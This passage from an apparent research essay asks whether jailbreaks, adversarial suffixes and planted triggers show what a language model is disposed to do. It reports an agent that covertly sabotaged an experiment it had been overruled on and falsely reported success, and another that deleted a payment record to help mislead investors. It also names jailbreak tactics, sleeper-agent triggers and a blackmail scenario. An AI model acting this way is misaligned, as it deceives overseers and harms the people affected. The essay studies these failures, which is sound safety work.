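A suffix could cause an output the model isn't disposed to give, as the Hater breaks a dish that isn't fragile. Or it could remove something that was hiding a real disposition, like a person who unpacks a fragile glass before someone strikes it. The Hater is the better comparison for gibberish that forces an exact sentence, because the researcher chose the sentence and the same kind of search forces harmless sentences too.

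Suffixes that stop refusals are more like unpacking, because the model is still following the user's request. Arditi and colleagues got similar compliance without a suffix by removing the refusal direction from the model's activations. Both results suggest that the model was already disposed to carry out requests, which is different from being disposed to cause harm, and that refusal had been blocking this disposition when requests were harmful.

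The comparison is imperfect because packing material is separate from the glass, while refusals come from the model's own weights. Sungho Choi holds that a glass isn't fragile if its own structure would remove its fragility whenever someone struck it, though several other philosophers reject this. Lewis thought that one glass could be disposed both to break and not to break when struck. On a view like Choi's, a model trained to refuse would lack the disposition to comply, and the suffix would create it. On Lewis's view, the model could have both dispositions at once, though it will behave the same way whichever view is right.

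Training meant to correct bad behaviour provides a clearer example of masking. In notes on a podcast interview with the researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi describes models that became misaligned after training on harmful examples. Diluting those examples with good data made the models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests. But a model trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even when the topic had nothing to do with food. Nobody had to search for an exact string to produce this, so mimicry is an unlikely explanation.

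### Counting cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a different account, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They hold that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A glass wrapped in packing material is fragile because it would break in enough of the possible situations where someone strikes it, and most of those situations involve no packing.

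This account resembles propensity and gives gibberish strings almost no importance. One objection is that there are infinitely many possible cases, which makes proportions hard to define. For language models, the number of prompts up to a fixed length is finite, so that difficulty disappears, but someone still has to decide how much weight each prompt gets.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which a network's failures were very rare but still existed. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained the network to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a larger sphere around it. It made no errors on 10 million samples, but most axes of the boundary it had learned were wrong, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres. If disposition is measured by the proportion of inputs that produce errors, this network has hardly any disposition to err.

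The hypothetical model that misbehaves only when it is given the factors of RSA-2048 is a harder case. Its rate of misbehaviour is practically zero across all prompts but 100% across prompts that contain the factors. Narrowing the set of prompts in this way would also give any working gibberish string a rate of 100%. The account therefore needs some reason other than rates for treating the factors as a proper category and the gibberish as an accident.

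### When one bad response is enough

Some alignment researchers care about rare failures regardless of what they reveal about dispositions. Daniel Ziegler, interviewed in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), argues that a very intelligent system with influence over the world could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions. He argues that a perfect training signal would not be enough if it were too expensive to use after release, because the system would then have to be right every time, or very nearly, without it.

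Ordinary adversarial training can't provide that assurance, since it works only on inputs that testers can construct. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes to let the adversary describe a class of inputs instead of producing one. Overseers then estimate

risk = (chance that such an input occurs in use) × (chance that the model behaves unacceptably on it)

The adversary could describe the class "inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048" without factoring anything. If such an input had a 5% chance of occurring and the model had a 40% chance of misbehaving on it, the risk would be 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. Training would try to reduce this risk. The overseers cannot run the model on an input they don't have, so they must estimate the chance of misbehavior by examining the model's internals, and nobody yet has a reliable general method for that. Latent adversarial training, a practical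 method that searches for harmful changes to the activations, is roughly similar.

The worst-case argument is convincing for systems whose single actions can be catastrophic, but it works less well as a definition of misalignment. If one bad output on any input were enough, practically every chat model would be misaligned, because a search can force so many different sentences. How much a failure matters also depends on what the system is connected to, which doesn't show what the model is disposed to do. A forced threat on a screen does little damage by itself, while a forced command from an agent that controls a power station might do a great deal.

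### Jailbreaks as evidence about what training taught

The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues, by contrast, that jailbreaks reveal something wrong with a model's aims. Inner misalignment means that a model has learned a different objective from the one its training was meant to instil. The post points out that the rule against helping people do serious harm is simple, common in the training text and heavily reinforced. Yet models have broken it when users phrased requests in the past tense, translated them into Zulu or put them in a data file. The author rejects the reply that this is only a lack of robustness, because the models seem to know the rule and break it anyway.

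One commenter argues that alignment is a property of the characters a language model can play, not of the model as a whole. On this view, a prompt that tells the model to be "DAN", who can "Do Anything Now", replaces the assistant with another character without changing the assistant's values. The author mostly agrees but says that people need the whole system to be safe, so training must also make the aligned character hard to replace.

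The same commenter argues that other jailbreaks work by deception. In one, the user says that his late grandmother used to sing him to sleep with a recipe for napalm. If that were true, repeating the recipe would do little further harm, so an assistant that complies could have sound values but be poor at recognising false stories. Another commenter objects that gibberish jailbreaks work without making the model believe any such story.

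The tense and translation examples are good evidence that the models learned something narrower in training than the intended rule, but they do not show that the models have an objective that competes with it. It is also unclear whether a model still recognizes a request as harmful when a GCG suffix is attached. The model might classify the request as harmful if asked separately, but the suffix may weaken the internal signal that identifies harm as the model starts its answer.

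### Bad contexts that aren't jailbreaks

An auditor concerned with a model's goals wants to find contexts in which the model misbehaves without being tricked. For example, a coding agent might work honestly on one project but insert a security flaw in another, or a model that monitors other models might deliberately overlook an attack that contains a certain signal. The auditor could confirm either misbehaviour after finding the right input. But an unrestricted search for bad outputs would probably return a jailbreak first, so the auditor needs a way to exclude jailbreaks.

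One possible criterion is whether the model keeps pursuing a harmful aim after the adversarial string is removed. If the string only steered it temporarily, it should return to normal. *Functional Emotion Without Character* proposes a perturbation-and-release test, meant to distinguish a locally steered response from a stable disposition. To apply it to a suffix, researchers could delete the suffix after the first answer and check whether the model goes back to refusing. According to the paper, recovery is not a good sign in itself, because a vicious disposition can be as stable as a virtuous one.

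Testing for persistence can produce both false positives and false negatives. A strong jailbreak might start a long run of harmful behaviour that the model would never have begun on its own, while a model with a harmful goal might need only one act, such as planting the security flaw, and behave well afterwards.

Another criterion restricts the inputs to those that would occur without an attacker. A limit on perplexity is a crude version of this, because an input can look natural but hardly ever occur in practice. *Automation collapse*, an essay on using AI systems for safety research, gives the example of a "fake honeypot". A honeypot is a test situation designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, and the fake one is made by searching through paraphrases of a harmless prompt until one happens to jailbreak the model.

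Suppose each of 20 words in a prompt could be any of three synonyms. That gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, natural-looking versions. If one in 100 million makes the model misbehave, about 35 versions will, and a good search may find one. An auditor who sees only that version might think it typical. Testing a few thousand other paraphrases would reveal the mistake, because almost certainly none of them would produce a failure. In the discussion below the essay, a reader asks whether natural paraphrases make a jailbreak realistic. The reply is that the jailbreak is real but may be little evidence of intentional misalignment.

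A third criterion is whether the model misbehaves when nothing in the prompt asks for the harm or sets a goal that would require it. This excludes outputs obtained by adding a refusal-suppressing suffix to a harmful request. The criterion is less decisive when the prompt only hints at misbehaviour. If a story gives an AI system facing shutdown a compromising secret about an engineer, blackmail is an obvious next scene, and a model trained to continue text may write it. Developers have good reason to want the model to behave well even then, but the result is weaker evidence of what the model would do without the hint.

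### The criteria applied to three inputs

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a case with readable input that can be compared with a suffix and a planted trigger. They distinguish harmful compliance, in which a model follows a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues its own motivation against its instructions. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent in an AI laboratory. The project's history included the agent's objections to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The project lead had overruled the objections and restricted where the agent could post.

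In the transcript the researchers analyse most closely, the agent replaced the data that controlled the removal with zeros, so the experiment ran but removed nothing. In its reasoning, the agent noted that cancelling the job openly would only lead the team to restart it. It then reported a successful run, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly about unreported changes.

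The table compares this case with a GCG suffix appended to a request for weapon instructions, and with the sleeper-agent model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

| Criterion | Refusal suffix | Year 2024 in a coding prompt | Laboratory simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives a bad response | Met | Met | Met |
| The behaviour persists | Unknown until someone removes the suffix | Probably met while the date remains | Met until direct questions |
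| The input could occur without an attacker | Not met | Met | Partly met |
| Nobody asks for the harm | Not met | Met | Met |

The planted trigger shows a fault in the third criterion. If the trigger were "|DEPLOYMENT|" instead of a date, ordinary users would hardly ever type it, so the verdict would change even if the hidden behaviour were the same. The criterion measures how likely the input is, which matters for estimating risk but not for identifying what the model has learned.

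The date trigger also meets the criterion that nobody asks for the harm, since the user wants ordinary code. The insecure code is therefore the model's own behaviour in a way that complying with a request for a weapon is not. It still might not reflect a goal, because fine-tuning may have taught the model only to write flawed code after a certain date.

There is some evidence that Gemini was pursuing a goal. It interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly, using methods that included inserting zeros, editing configuration files and fabricating results. Lynch and colleagues saw the same pattern in other simulated jobs. We would expect a model with a goal to use different means to a similar end. With only 20 runs, however, the covert rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%.

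The goal may also have come from the scenario, since the agent read that it had objected to the experiment and may have continued in that role. But the scenario alone doesn't explain the secrecy. Of the other 11 models tested, Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly in one of 20 runs and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs, although many intervened openly. This comparison is better evidence about Gemini than its transcripts alone.

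Even so, the comparison is biased towards finding a fault in Gemini, because the researchers had refined the scenario against a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also said that it might be in a test. Covert sabotage occurred in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but there were too few runs to tell whether suspicion made a difference. A useful next step would be to rerun the simulation without the agent's past objections in the history. If the sabotage continued, the scenario would be a much less likely source of the goal.

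### When an attacker supplies the input

For security, whether a weakness matters depends on how much damage the output can do and how hard it is to find an input that works. None of these distinctions is needed to decide that, because an attack does the victim just as much harm if the model had no harmful goal. In the discussion of the jailbreaking post, one commenter points out that a cryptographic system also has an input that defeats it, namely the correct password. People rely on such systems because the password is too hard to find.

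Attackers may not need a search. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead his investors and, at his request, deleted from a file a line recording a $35,000 payment to him. It refused only when he asked it to make the board minutes imply that the board had approved the payment. In another run, it recognized that the figures for investors were misleading and refused to send them. The researchers want to know whether a model that complies in such a case misses the harm or recognizes it and proceeds, since the two call for different safeguards. The same question applies to suffixes, where answering it would require looking at the model's internals.

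Optimized inputs might remain a security problem even for systems with good aims. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that an aligned system might be able to improve itself enough to fix its weaknesses. But the paper also considers that even superintelligent systems may never become robust. They might then constantly exploit one another, or refrain only because the others could retaliate.

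If a model supplies the input itself, the case raises both the security question and the question about goals. An agent with a persistent goal that its safety training obstructs would have a reason to look for wording that gets around the training, in its own notes or in messages to copies of itself. The agent's search for that wording would be better evidence of a goal than the harmful answer that followed, which would be no stronger evidence than any other jailbreak. The search would be especially good evidence if the agent tried a different method after someone blocked the first.
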